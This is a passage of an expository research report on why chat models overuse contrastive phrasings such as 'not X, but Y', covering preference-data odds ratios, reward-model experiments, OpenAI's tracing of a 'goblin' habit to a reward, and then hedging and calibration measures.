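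Answers cut off at the length limit matter most for base models, which often keep writing until they reach it. When Peng and colleagues exclude these answers, the increase in OLMo 2 from base to SFT becomes a decrease. In MiMo, a good part of the measured rate comes from repetition in a few answers. Only three model families show a rise at SFT that neither problem affects, and in two of them the rise is less than 0.02.

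### Why the Mandarin and English results differ

The two studies disagree about Tülu 3 8B. In Mandarin, DPO raises the rate of "not X, but Y". In English, Zamaraeva and colleagues find no sign that DPO or the later training stage with checkable rewards adds "rather than". In papers written from 2019 abstracts, the rate of "rather than" goes from 0.04 after SFT to 0.09 after DPO, then back to 0.04 after the final stage. In papers written from 2026 abstracts, it falls from 0.44 to 0.22 and then to 0.21.

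The disagreement is only about DPO. Zamaraeva and colleagues didn't test the base model, so their results don't show whether SFT adds the construction. Peng and colleagues didn't test any checkpoint after DPO.

One possible reason is that DPO affects only some wordings. "Rather than" is less noticeable in a sentence than "not X, but Y", which makes the rejection explicit. Zamaraeva and colleagues don't report "not X but Y" for each training stage, so nobody has made a direct comparison. The closest English wording they tracked through the stages, "X, not Y", never exceeded 0.02 uses per 1,000 words in Tülu's first drafts.

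The languages also differ, but Tülu is very unlikely to have learned the Mandarin construction from Mandarin examples during DPO. Only 161 of the roughly 544,000 answers in its preference pairs contain it. If DPO did raise the Mandarin rate, it probably did so indirectly, for example by carrying over a preference from English or by making Chinese answers more explanatory.

Genre could also matter. Tülu's preference pairs are answers to general requests, so a habit learned from them might appear in Peng and colleagues' chat answers but not in a research paper, which has its own conventions.

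The last reason is that there is too little text. Tülu's papers were about a quarter as long as requested. The 45 papers that its SFT version wrote from 2019 abstracts total roughly 58,000 words, which would contain four uses of "rather than" at the human rate. If DPO had doubled the rate, there would be about eight, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

These 58,000 words are enough to rule out a large effect, since they would contain more than 40 uses at Claude Opus's rate. Short papers don't explain the gap either, because Claude Haiku used the phrase slightly more often than the other two Claude models, though its papers were less than half as long.

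The two results are therefore compatible with DPO having a small effect, which the Mandarin test detected but the English test was too small to detect. Neither study found an open checkpoint that used the construction nearly as often as current commercial models do.

### What an explanation has to account for

Preference training is the most obvious possible cause, since raters and reward models often favour the construction. Other explanations don't involve raters, and the counts partly constrain them.

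On the same 2019 abstracts, GPT-5.6 Sol used "rather than" 20 times as often as GPT-4o. Both are commercial chat models from OpenAI, so whatever caused the increase either first appeared after GPT-4o or became much stronger after it. The timing for Claude is unknown because Zamaraeva and colleagues couldn't run any Claude model older than Haiku 4.5, released in 2025.

The increase may have come earlier for other wordings. Barron's "not just" pattern doubled in 2024, when GPT-4o was new and the research papers it wrote used "rather than" no more often than human-written ones. If chatbots caused that doubling, they began overusing "not just" before "rather than".

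### Marketing prose in the training data

One popular explanation is that models learn the construction from web text. Advertisements, headlines and LinkedIn posts are full of sentences like "It's not a mattress, it's a better morning", and base models are trained on large amounts of such text. An article from McGill University on other marks of AI style, such as em dashes and "delve", attributes them to the training data and the way that data is assessed. It notes that more than 60% of the data for early models such as GPT-3 came from web crawls.

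Pretraining alone does not seem to produce the habit, which suggests that post-training contributes to it. The base models in Peng and colleagues' study use the Mandarin construction less than people do. Graphite's comparison points the same way for English. GPT-6 Astra used corrective framing 12 times as often as human-written web articles did, whereas a model that simply reproduced the web would use it about as often as the average web article.

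In the Carnegie Mellon results that Johndrow describes, post-trained models differed most from human writers. This also suggests that pretraining isn't the whole cause, although the results don't cover corrective framing.

A model learns the construction, and the kinds of text that use it, during pretraining. Post-training could then produce the high rates by pushing the model's answers towards the style of a sales page.

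### Imitation of model-written answers

A model could also pick up the habit during SFT by training on an older model's answers. If so, its rate of use should rise at that stage to about the older model's rate.

Tülu 3 is consistent with the prediction. Its SFT data includes answers by GPT-4o, which used "rather than" at about the human rate in its papers, and Tülu's rate after SFT was similarly low. The small increases at SFT in Mandarin are also broadly consistent with the prediction, apart from the problems with OLMo 2 and MiMo.

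A stronger test would use a student of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol, which should pick up the habit at SFT, but neither study includes one. Imitation also doesn't explain how the first model acquired the habit.

### Rewards for checkable answers

Eryk Salvaggio suspects that the construction arises during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage in which a program checks a model's solutions. He makes his case in *It's Not Just X. It's Y* (2026), an essay in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests.

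Salvaggio gives the example of two friends trying to remember which day they saw a weird dog. One says Thursday, but the other was out of town that day. They try Wednesday, which was a friend's birthday, and then recall that the party was on Friday and that they saw the dog on the way there. They find the right day by proposing an answer, rejecting it and replacing it. A model that writes out its reasoning on a maths problem does something similar, and when it reaches the correct result, training makes the words it used along the way more likely. Salvaggio lists "wait", "alternatively" and "suppose" among the words that could become more likely this way, and thinks that "it's not X, it's Y" does too.

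The timing fits this explanation. GPT-4o came before companies used this kind of training heavily, and the models with high rates came after. But commercial training also changed in many other ways during the same period, and Salvaggio gives no counts.

The only direct test comes from Tülu 3, whose rate of "rather than" didn't rise when developers added training with checkable rewards. This is weak evidence against the idea that such training raises the rate, because the stage was small. A model with far more of this training would be a better test.

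The mechanism also doesn't fully explain the unneeded corrections that readers complain about. Training of this kind would reward useful corrections in the model's working, such as rejecting Thursday and Wednesday, which were real possibilities for the two friends. It would produce unneeded ones only if the wording spread from the working to the finished answer, and from real possibilities to ones that nobody had in mind.

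### AI text returning to the training data

Models now train on web text that older models partly wrote. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that 36% of new online articles were mainly AI-generated within a year of ChatGPT's launch, and 48% after two years. The share has been roughly 50% since early 2025. Researchers who study this spread warn that training on such text could create a feedback loop, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

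Graphite's estimate relies on AI detectors, which make mistakes. The Pew Research Center ran a different detector on almost half a million English web pages from the past five years. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which people presumably wrote. Pew also compared it with a second detector, and both showed a steady rise in AI text.

So a loop is possible. If it were causing the habit, base models trained on newer web text would use the construction more than older ones, and the rate would climb gradually. Peng and colleagues' base models can't be used to test the first prediction, because they came out in 2024 and 2025 and much of their training text is older still.

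The second prediction doesn't fit the data well. The rate of "X, not Y" in papers written from 2019 abstracts rose from 0.22 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.23 with GPT-6 Sol. A more than fivefold jump between two closely related models seems more likely to come from a change in how OpenAI trained them than from a slow shift in the web.

The loop can pass corrective framing on to new models, but some other part of training has to keep raising the rate. Suppose half of a model's training text came from people and the other half from a model that used corrective framing 12 times as often. The mixture would contain 6.5 times the human rate, and a new model that reproduced that rate would use the construction about half as often as the old one. Real training data contains much less AI text than that because it includes decades of older writing, so the new model's rate would be even lower.

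## How raters and reward models favour the construction

Preference training will keep raising the rate of corrective framing if raters tend to choose answers that contain it. In most of the public data they do, by a small margin that varies with the wording and the rater. Several open reward models also score a text higher when it contains a contrast.

### Odds ratios in four collections of preference pairs

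Zamaraeva and colleagues estimated how five wordings change the odds that a rater chooses an answer. For each preference pair, they recorded which of the two answers contained the wording and how long each answer was. They then fitted a model of this form:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(b\,(f_A - f_B) + c\,(\log \ell_A - \log \ell_B)\big)$$

Here *f* is 1 if an answer contains the wording and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the answer's length, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The odds ratio is *e* to the power of *b*. When both answers contain the wording, or neither does, the first term is zero and the pair provides no information about *b*. The second term accounts for raters' preference for long answers, which are more likely to contain any given phrase.

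| Wording | HelpSteer2 (people rated) | HelpSteer3 (people rated) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 rated) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o rated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not only/just/merely X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

In all four collections, an answer is more likely to be chosen if it contains "not only X but Y" or a variant. "Rather than" has the same effect in three collections, most strongly in the two that people rated, but makes no difference to GPT-4's choices. An odds ratio of 1.37 means that raters choose the answer with "rather than" 58% of the time when the two answers are equally long. GPT-4o's ratio of 1.09 means that it chooses that answer 52% of the time.

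The LLM judges rate answers with the plainer forms lower. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.81 for "not X but Y" means that an answer with this wording wins only 45% of the time against an equally long answer without it. Both judges also rate "instead of" lower, while HelpSteer3's raters favour all five wordings. A developer who relies on GPT-4o's ratings therefore trains a model towards "not only X but Y" and away from "not X but Y". GPT-4o may rate "not only X but Y" higher because it makes two claims about the subject, while "not X but Y" rejects the first and asserts only the second.

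The gap between people and LLM judges could come from differences in the collections' prompts or in the models that wrote the answers, so it would be premature to conclude that people like these contrasts more than LLM judges do. HelpSteer2's figures are the least precise because it has only 7,000 pairs, and only those in which exactly one answer contains the phrase affect its ratio. A fair comparison would have people and an LLM judge rate the same pairs.

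According to Il Post, the AI researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty finds it plausible that raters gave higher marks to answers with "it's not X, it's Y", perhaps because the wording made an answer seem reasoned, as if it had moved from a poor description to a better one. The human ratings are consistent with a preference for the construction. Nobody has tested his explanation, which would require asking raters for their reasons.

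### The Mandarin construction in the same preference data

Peng and colleagues searched the preference pairs of two open models, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, for the Chinese construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). It appears in 14.7% more chosen answers than rejected ones for Tülu 3, and in 26.5% more for OLMo 2. This looks like the opposite of the English result, in which GPT-4o marks down "not X but Y" in the same Tülu 3 pairs.

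The percentages come from very few answers. Among 271,958 Tülu 3 pairs, 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones contain the construction. If each of those 161 answers had been equally likely to be chosen or rejected, a gap of 11 or more would still occur about 40% of the time. Among 376,910 OLMo 2 pairs, the counts are 253 chosen and 200 rejected, a gap that would occur by chance only about 1% to 2% of the time.

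Length is a bigger problem. If chosen answers are 15% longer than rejected ones on average, and a rare phrase is equally common per word in both, the phrase will appear in about 15% more chosen answers than rejected ones, even if no rater cares about it. The figures of 14.7% and 26.5% aren't adjusted for length, though the English odds ratios are.

When Peng and colleagues adjust for length and for the proportion of Chinese characters, the odds ratio falls to 0.95 for Tülu 3 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33) and is 1.04 for OLMo 2 (0.84 to 1.29). Both intervals include 1, so the adjusted results show no sign that raters prefer the Mandarin construction. The Tülu 3 interval also includes 0.81, the English ratio for "not X but Y", so the two studies are compatible.

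The agreement between Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 adds little evidence, because the two collections share most of their prompts. Of the Tülu 3 prompts, 99.7% also appear in the OLMo 2 data, where they make up 72% of the prompts.

### Scoring an English sentence with and without its contrast

Two answers to the same prompt differ in many ways besides one phrase. To isolate the contrast, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from research papers, 90 of them from 2019, and had reward models score three versions of each. An invented example shows the edits:

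- **Original:** We test the parser on new dialogues rather than on its training data.
- **Clause deleted:** We test the parser on new dialogues.
- **Neutral clause:** We test the parser on new dialogues from the same public collection.

The neutral clause is a control, because a reward model could prefer the original simply for its extra content. It contains no contrast and matches the contrast's length to within a word. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one for each sentence. The reward models received each version as a chatbot's reply to a user who had supplied the preceding sentence of the paper and asked for the next one.

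All four reward models belong to one family, Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives average differences in reward.

| Reward model | Neutral clause vs no clause | Contrast vs no clause | Contrast vs neutral clause | Sentences in which the contrast beat the neutral clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.62 | +0.88 | +0.26 | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.54 | +0.83 | +0.29 | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.91 | +1.54 | +0.63 | 71% |
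| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.33 | +2.46 | +1.13 | 70% |

Between 54% and 70% of the gain comes from having any clause in that position, and the rest comes from the contrast. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, an advantage of 0.26 over the neutral clause corresponds to odds of 1.3 to 1 in favour of the contrast, and an advantage of 1.13 to odds of 3.1 to 1.

Tone doesn't explain the difference. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol rate how positive each version sounds, and the contrast kept its advantage in all four models when they held that rating fixed.

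The advantage could still come from the clause's content. In the invented example, "rather than on its training data" implies that the test was fair, and a reward model that favours such information would score it higher in any wording. Comparing each contrast with only one neutral clause can't separate the effect of its form from the effect of its content. A model also wrote the neutral clauses without having done the research, so some probably fit the paper less well than the original clauses.

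The effect was weaker for the 2019 sentences, which people wrote without chatbots. Only two of the four reward models clearly scored the contrast above the neutral clause. With 90 sentences the test is less sensitive, but the average advantages were also smaller, ranging from 0.07 to 0.96.

Two of the researchers had separately marked which contrasts annoyed them. With clause length held fixed, three of the four reward models gave a larger bonus to the contrasts that annoyed one researcher than to those the same researcher found acceptable. The other researcher's labels showed no such difference. Training against those three models would therefore encourage the contrasts that annoy the first researcher more than the ones that researcher accepts.

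### Moving or deleting the rejected alternative in Mandarin answers

Peng and colleagues ran a similar test on whole chatbot answers in Mandarin, using two different edits. One moves the rejected alternative to the end, and the other removes it. In the slow computer example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" would become either "the bottleneck is disk I/O, not the CPU" or "the bottleneck is disk I/O".

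Five open reward models scored the answers. For corrections the decision tree had labelled optional, FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of non-tied comparisons. ArmoRM scored it higher slightly more often than not, and InternLM2 scored the reverse order higher more often.

Editing an answer can also make it worse in general, for example if the next sentence no longer follows smoothly. Peng and colleagues therefore had another language model, Tencent's HY3, rate every version on 24 aspects of quality, and repeated the analysis on the pairs with identical ratings. The table shows how often each reward model scored the original higher in those pairs, excluding ties.

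| Reward model | Original vs reordered | Original vs rejected alternative deleted |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

The reordering test compares two forms of corrective framing, "not X, but Y" and "Y, not X", so it can only show which form a reward model scores higher. The deletion test is more direct evidence about the habit because it removes X, the rejected alternative. Three of the five models score answers clearly higher when X is kept, and three score the original order higher, but only FsfairX and Skywork do both. OffsetBias scores "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X" but gives almost the same score whether or not the answer mentions X.

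These percentages come from 57 to 71 pairs per model, and some models often gave both versions the same score. Skywork did so in 26 of its 67 reordering comparisons. With those ties counted, it scored the original order higher in 45% of comparisons.

Taken together, the five reward models give a correction barely more credit when the decision tree classes it as one the reader needs. Deleting the rejected alternative lowers the score of a substantive correction by only 0.015 standard deviations more than that of an optional one, and for reordering the difference is indistinguishable from zero.

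### LLM judges and unneeded corrections

Peng and colleagues also had two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare the original answers with the edited ones. They told the judges to consider correctness, helpfulness, relevance, concision and completeness, and creativity where it applied. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, because LLM judges tend to favour an answer based on its position.

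A score of 1 means the judge strongly preferred the original both times, 0 means it strongly preferred the edited version both times, and 0.5 is a tie. A judge that slightly prefers the original both times gives 0.75.

When the edit deleted the rejected alternative, Claude's average score was 0.632 for substantive corrections, 0.630 for unlicensed ones and 0.638 for redundant ones. Its scores favoured keeping a correction by nearly the same margin whether or not the context gave a reason for it. For the reordered answers, the averages were 0.567, 0.563 and 0.565. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores were closer to neutral, and they didn't depend on whether the reader needed the correction either. For unlicensed corrections, it averaged 0.519 for deletion and 0.517 for reordering.

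With about 140 substantive and 74 unlicensed cases, the test could miss a difference of around 0.03 in Claude's preference between the two groups. A difference that small would hardly help, because Claude's preference for unneeded corrections is above a tie by about four times that amount.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had labelled these corrections using the decision tree. But when it compared answers under a general rubric, it preferred those that kept even the kind it had labelled optional. Being able to recognise an unneeded contrast evidently doesn't affect a model's ratings unless the instructions include this check.

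The two sports texts discussed earlier show what the judge rewarded. In the swimmer's victory speech, where the correction was substantive, the judge's explanation was that rejecting first and then asserting was "more natural" and had "more emotional impact". In the commentary on Lionel Messi's title, where the correction was unlicensed, the judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but chose it anyway because it read "smoothly and passionately". Of the reward models FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias, only one scored the original Messi sentence above the version without the rejected alternative.

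### From a slight preference to a common phrase

Most of these preferences are slight, but under the formula given earlier for the optimum of preference training they can still have a large effect. With β as the penalty for departing from the starting model, a phrase with an odds ratio of OR goes from a share *p* of answers to a share *p*′:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \mathrm{OR}^{1/\beta}$$

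When β is 0.1, training raises the odds ratio to the tenth power. The table shows the effect on a phrase that the starting model uses in 5% of its answers.

| Wording and collection | Odds ratio | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than", HelpSteer2 | 1.37 | 6.7% | 9.0% | 55% |
| "rather than", HelpSteer3 | 1.24 | 6.1% | 7.5% | 31% |
| "rather than", Tülu 3 | 1.09 | 5.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
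| "not X but Y", Tülu 3 | 0.81 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 0.6% |

At β = 1, the four shares are close together. At β = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the same preferences leave one phrase in half of all answers and nearly eliminate another. Two developers with similar raters could therefore end up with very different models. This could also explain why a model drops one wording while overusing another.

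The calculation treats the odds ratio as the effect of the phrase itself and assumes that the reward model has learned it exactly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which analyses how a temporary shift in raters' state can carry over into the trained model, derives the same multiplier. It also explains that independent quirks cancel out when averaged over many raters, while a leaning that many raters share remains in the reward. No one has yet measured the size of the effect in actual systems.

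The calculation also assumes that answers with and without the phrase otherwise earn the same range of rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, a type of answer becomes more common exactly when its average value of *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> is higher than that of the alternatives. The range matters because this average gives enormous weight to a few answers with very high rewards.

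For example, suppose that β is 0.1 and every answer without the phrase has a reward of 0, and so a weight of 1. Of the answers with the phrase, 99% have a reward of −0.1 and 1% have a reward of 0.6. Raters would choose the answers with the phrase slightly less than half the time. But the 1% with the higher reward have a weight of about 400 each, which raises the average weight of answers with the phrase to 4.4, and the phrase goes from 5% of answers to 19%. Training can therefore make a phrase more common even when its odds ratio is below 1.

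Finally, the formula describes the result of perfect training, and real training can stop well short of it. PPO, a common training algorithm, adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of scored answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes PPO as one way to approximately solve the problem. If developers stop after a limited number of batches, the model remains somewhere between its starting point and the optimum. If the starting model rarely writes a phrase, few batches contain it, so PPO has few chances to reinforce it.

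Tülu 3 8B's preference data favours "rather than" at 1.09. Its papers show no lasting rise in the phrase, but they contain too little text to rule out a small one.

### How OpenAI traced a habit to a reward

A company can look at its own rewards directly, and OpenAI has published one such investigation, into its models' habit of mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team investigating the complaints to check for those words too. "Goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent.

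The numbers were still too small to alarm anyone. They rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

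The Nerdy instructions, which called for playful language, were part of the cause. To find out whether training had also contributed, the team compared the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. One reward, which developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

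Developers applied this reward only in the Nerdy setting, but as mentions increased in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. A similar process could explain how a preference for corrective framing spreads from one language or type of answer to others.

OpenAI also describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. Some highly rewarded answers contain the word, so the model uses it more. Developers then include some of the model's answers in the SFT data, which makes the word even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

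Such a loop can make up for a weak preference or a high β. With the ratio of 1.37 for "rather than" and β at 0.5, one round of training raises the share of answers containing it from 5% to 9%. If each new model starts from the previous one's answers and gets the same training, the share reaches 16% after the second round and 26% after the third.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting, so OpenAI added an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. The account doesn't include results for a model trained entirely without the reward, which would be the best test of the diagnosis.

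Corrective framing would be harder to trace than the goblins. A goblin is almost always out of place in an answer about software, so a word search finds nearly every case. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Corrective framing is often legitimate too, since almost half of the Mandarin uses that Peng and colleagues labelled were substantive. The goblins also had an obvious origin in one personality, but no comparable clue is public for corrective framing, which appears in models from several companies.

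The method would also work for unneeded contrasts, though. A developer could take answers to the same task from a training run, sort them by whether they contain one, and check which reward favours the answers that do.

### Why comparing two answers misses repetition

A person who asks a chatbot ten questions in a day may get ten answers that begin "It's not just". Each of them might win a comparison with an answer that begins differently. If a different rater makes each comparison, no rater sees the repetition, so the ratings reflect the small advantage of each opening but not the drawback of repeating it.

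The training objective also fails to account for repetition across answers. Its reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), depends on one prompt and one answer, and training maximises the average, so the phrase adds as much reward in the tenth answer as in the first. The penalty for departing from the starting model restrains the phrase somewhat, but it applies to any change in the model's wording and doesn't increase when a user has already seen the phrase.

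Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the construction is overused because a contrast can make a single answer look careful, and its drawback becomes apparent only when it recurs throughout a paper or a whole literature. This explanation depends on raters liking the construction the first time they see it, which the human ratings support better than GPT-4o's do.

Raters can notice repetition within one answer. In the OLMo 2 data, the chosen answers that contain the Mandarin construction use it 1.21 times on average and the rejected ones 1.36 times, as one would expect if raters dislike repeats. But repetition doesn't reliably lead to rejection, and one chosen answer in the Tülu 3 data uses the construction 41 times.

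The English odds ratios can't show whether a second or third use hurts an answer, because they record only whether the wording occurs. When a pair comes from late in a conversation, a rater who reads the earlier turns can see that the phrase has come up before, but can't see the user's other conversations.

To account for repetition, a rater would have to compare sets of answers, such as two models' answers to the same ten questions. A developer could also count how often a phrase occurs across many answers and subtract a penalty from the reward. Ordinary preference pairs include neither comparisons between sets nor phrase counts.

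### When the phrase merely accompanies a better answer

The English odds ratios control only for length, so a phrase can have a high ratio just because it is more common in answers that are better for other reasons.

The models that wrote the answers are an obvious confounder. The Tülu 3 pairs contain answers from 24 models, some much stronger than others. Suppose that a strong model wins 70% of its comparisons with a weak one because its answers are more accurate. Suppose also that the strong model uses "rather than" in 20% of its answers, the weak model uses it in 10%, and raters ignore the phrase.

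In 1,000 pairs, we would expect 180 where only the strong model's answer has the phrase and 80 where only the weak model's does. The answer with the phrase wins 126 of the first group and 24 of the second, for a total of 150 wins and 110 losses. The odds ratio is 1.36, almost exactly the figure for "rather than" in HelpSteer2. Controlling for length wouldn't change this ratio if both models write answers of the same length.

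Such a ratio can still affect training, even if raters don't care about the phrase. A reward model that can't judge accuracy well will learn that "rather than" is associated with winning answers and score the phrase itself more highly, while one that recognises accurate answers directly doesn't need that clue.

The edited pairs avoid part of this problem because the same sentence or answer appears with and without its contrast. Some open reward models score the version with the contrast clause higher, though what the clause says could account for the difference. The pairs don't show what a chat model learns from those higher scores. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same preference pairs, once with the unneeded contrasts edited out. Neither team has done this, and Peng and colleagues write that this kind of controlled retraining is needed to identify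 which data or training stage causes the rise.

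## When a hedge is warranted

Chat models give most of their wrong answers to factual questions without a hedge, yet they tell nearly everyone who describes a symptom to see a professional. These findings concern two of at least five kinds of hedge, each of which needs its own justification. The examples here are invented answers to questions about melatonin, a hormone some people take to help them sleep.

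| Kind of hedge | Example | Warranted when |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a fact | "Chemists probably first isolated melatonin in 1958." | Claims worded this way are wrong more often than plain ones |
| Limit of scope | "It helped adults with jet lag, but the trial didn't include children." | The evidence stops there and a reader might apply the claim more widely |
| Balance between contested views | "Paediatricians disagree about giving it to healthy children." | Informed people do disagree |
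| Safety disclaimer | "Ask a pharmacist first if you take blood thinners." | Following the answer carries a risk that the advice would reduce |
| Remark about being an AI | "As an AI, I can't check your prescriptions." | The limitation affects the answer and the reader might overlook it |

Calibration measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are correct, so it can test only hedges that express doubt about a fact. Advice such as "Ask a pharmacist first" is not a claim that can be scored as correct or incorrect. Whether it is warranted depends on how dangerous the drug combination is.

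Refusals and requests for clarification need a separate count because they give no answer that could be right or wrong. "I'm not sure which team you mean" sounds like a hedge, but it weakens no claim. Raters can easily mistake such replies for wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026), two raters did this with many requests for clarification, which partly explains why they agreed on 92.5% of a shared sample. When the team rechecked 468 replies, it reclassified 247 as non-answers. If such replies count as errors, their "I'm not sure" makes hedges look better at flagging errors than they are.

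### The same accuracy with and without useful hedges

Hedges on factual claims are warranted if they track the chance of error, so that hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. A single answer isn't enough to test this, because an answer hedged with "probably" can turn out to be right even when the doubt was justified, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain can be sound even if the day stays dry.

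Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It hedges 40 answers, 38 of them correct, and states the other 60 plainly, 57 of them correct. Both groups are 95% correct, so the hedges don't help a reader decide which answers to check.

Now suppose the model still gets 95 answers right but hedges only ten. Four of the hedged answers are wrong, as is one of the 90 plain answers. A reader who checked the ten hedged answers would catch four of the five mistakes.

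Researchers often summarise this difference as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For hedges, it is the probability that a randomly picked wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly picked correct one, with ties counting as half. Hedges that carry no information score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. The first set of answers scores 0.5 and the second 0.87.

### Turning words into probabilities

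The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), needs a number for the confidence in each answer. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the number of answers in all bins, acc<sub>b</sub> is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and conf<sub>b</sub> is their average confidence. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 70% and a plain statement to mean 100%. In the first set of 100 answers, the hedged ones are correct 25 percentage points more often than readers expect and the plain ones 5 points less often, which gives an ECE of 0.13. In the second set, the ECE is 0.02.

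A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful hedges. If a model got 95 of 100 answers right and attached "I'm 95% sure" to all of them, its ECE would be zero, but readers would have no idea which five were wrong. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), rewards separating doubtful answers from reliable ones. Lower is better. This model would score 0.048, while one that said 60% for ten doubtful answers and 99% for the rest would score 0.034.

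A useful confidence estimate is hard to get from a model because the percentages models report tend to be too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were.

Researchers can also convert phrases into numbers by asking people how likely a claim sounds. But people read very different amounts of doubt into the same phrase, so *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) calls its own use of average ratings suboptimal. Models can also use these phrases differently from people. For GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports a mean probability of 0.710 for "I think" and 0.645 for "I'm confident".

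The simplest method counts hedge words instead of using probabilities, so its results depend heavily on which words are counted. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier lists into 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of them signal uncertainty, 46 signal certainty (such as "definitely") and 104 signal neither (such as "atypical"). Counting all 536 terms would therefore classify some confident sentences as hedged.

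Counting hedging phrases can show how often models use them, but not whether the hedged claims were wrong more often than the others. In *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), markers of "performed" hesitancy, which the study distinguishes from genuine signs of uncertainty, were about twice as dense in model-written texts as in human ones (0.114, compared with 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for non-experts).

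### Comparing a model's wording with its repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether its answers agree. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared this consistency with the model's wording. For each answer, they drew 20 more answers to the same question and took the share that didn't contradict the first as the model's confidence. Another language model, Gemini Ultra, rated decisiveness, meaning how likely the claim would seem to someone who had only the answer to go on. The score for an answer with *n* claims is

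$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{dec}_i - \text{conf}_i\right|$$

where dec<sub>i</sub> is the decisiveness of claim *i* and conf<sub>i</sub> is the model's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose a model states without a hedge that a novelist was born in 1931, and 8 of the 20 repeat answers give another year. Its confidence is 0.6 and its decisiveness is 1, so the score is 0.6. The measure penalises the missing hedge, since one that readers take to mean 60% would raise the score to 1. It also penalises unnecessary hedges. If all 20 repeat answers had agreed on 1931, the same hedge would have lowered the score from 1 to 0.6.

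To compare models, Yona and colleagues average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that never hedges then gets 0.5, because each of its scores equals its confidence. The five GPT and Gemini models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions, and none hedged without being told to. When instructed to hedge if unsure, some did better, and the best scored 0.70. But the hedges matched the models' confidence only weakly. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge some they gave inconsistently.

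A larger test a year later had similar results. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets, including general knowledge, science and maths. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and their wording was almost fully decisive even when their repeated answers disagreed widely. With the most effective of four simple instructions for each dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

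This measure does not account for whether answers are correct. If a model gives the same false date 20 times, its confidence is 1, and stating that date without a hedge gets a perfect score. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated ECE and Brier scores, which compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. The link between the two kinds of calibration was often weak. For the four versions of Tülu 3, the wording tended to match the models' confidence better in tests where that confidence was a worse guide to accuracy (correlations of 0.30 to 0.66).

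### How often hedged answers are wrong

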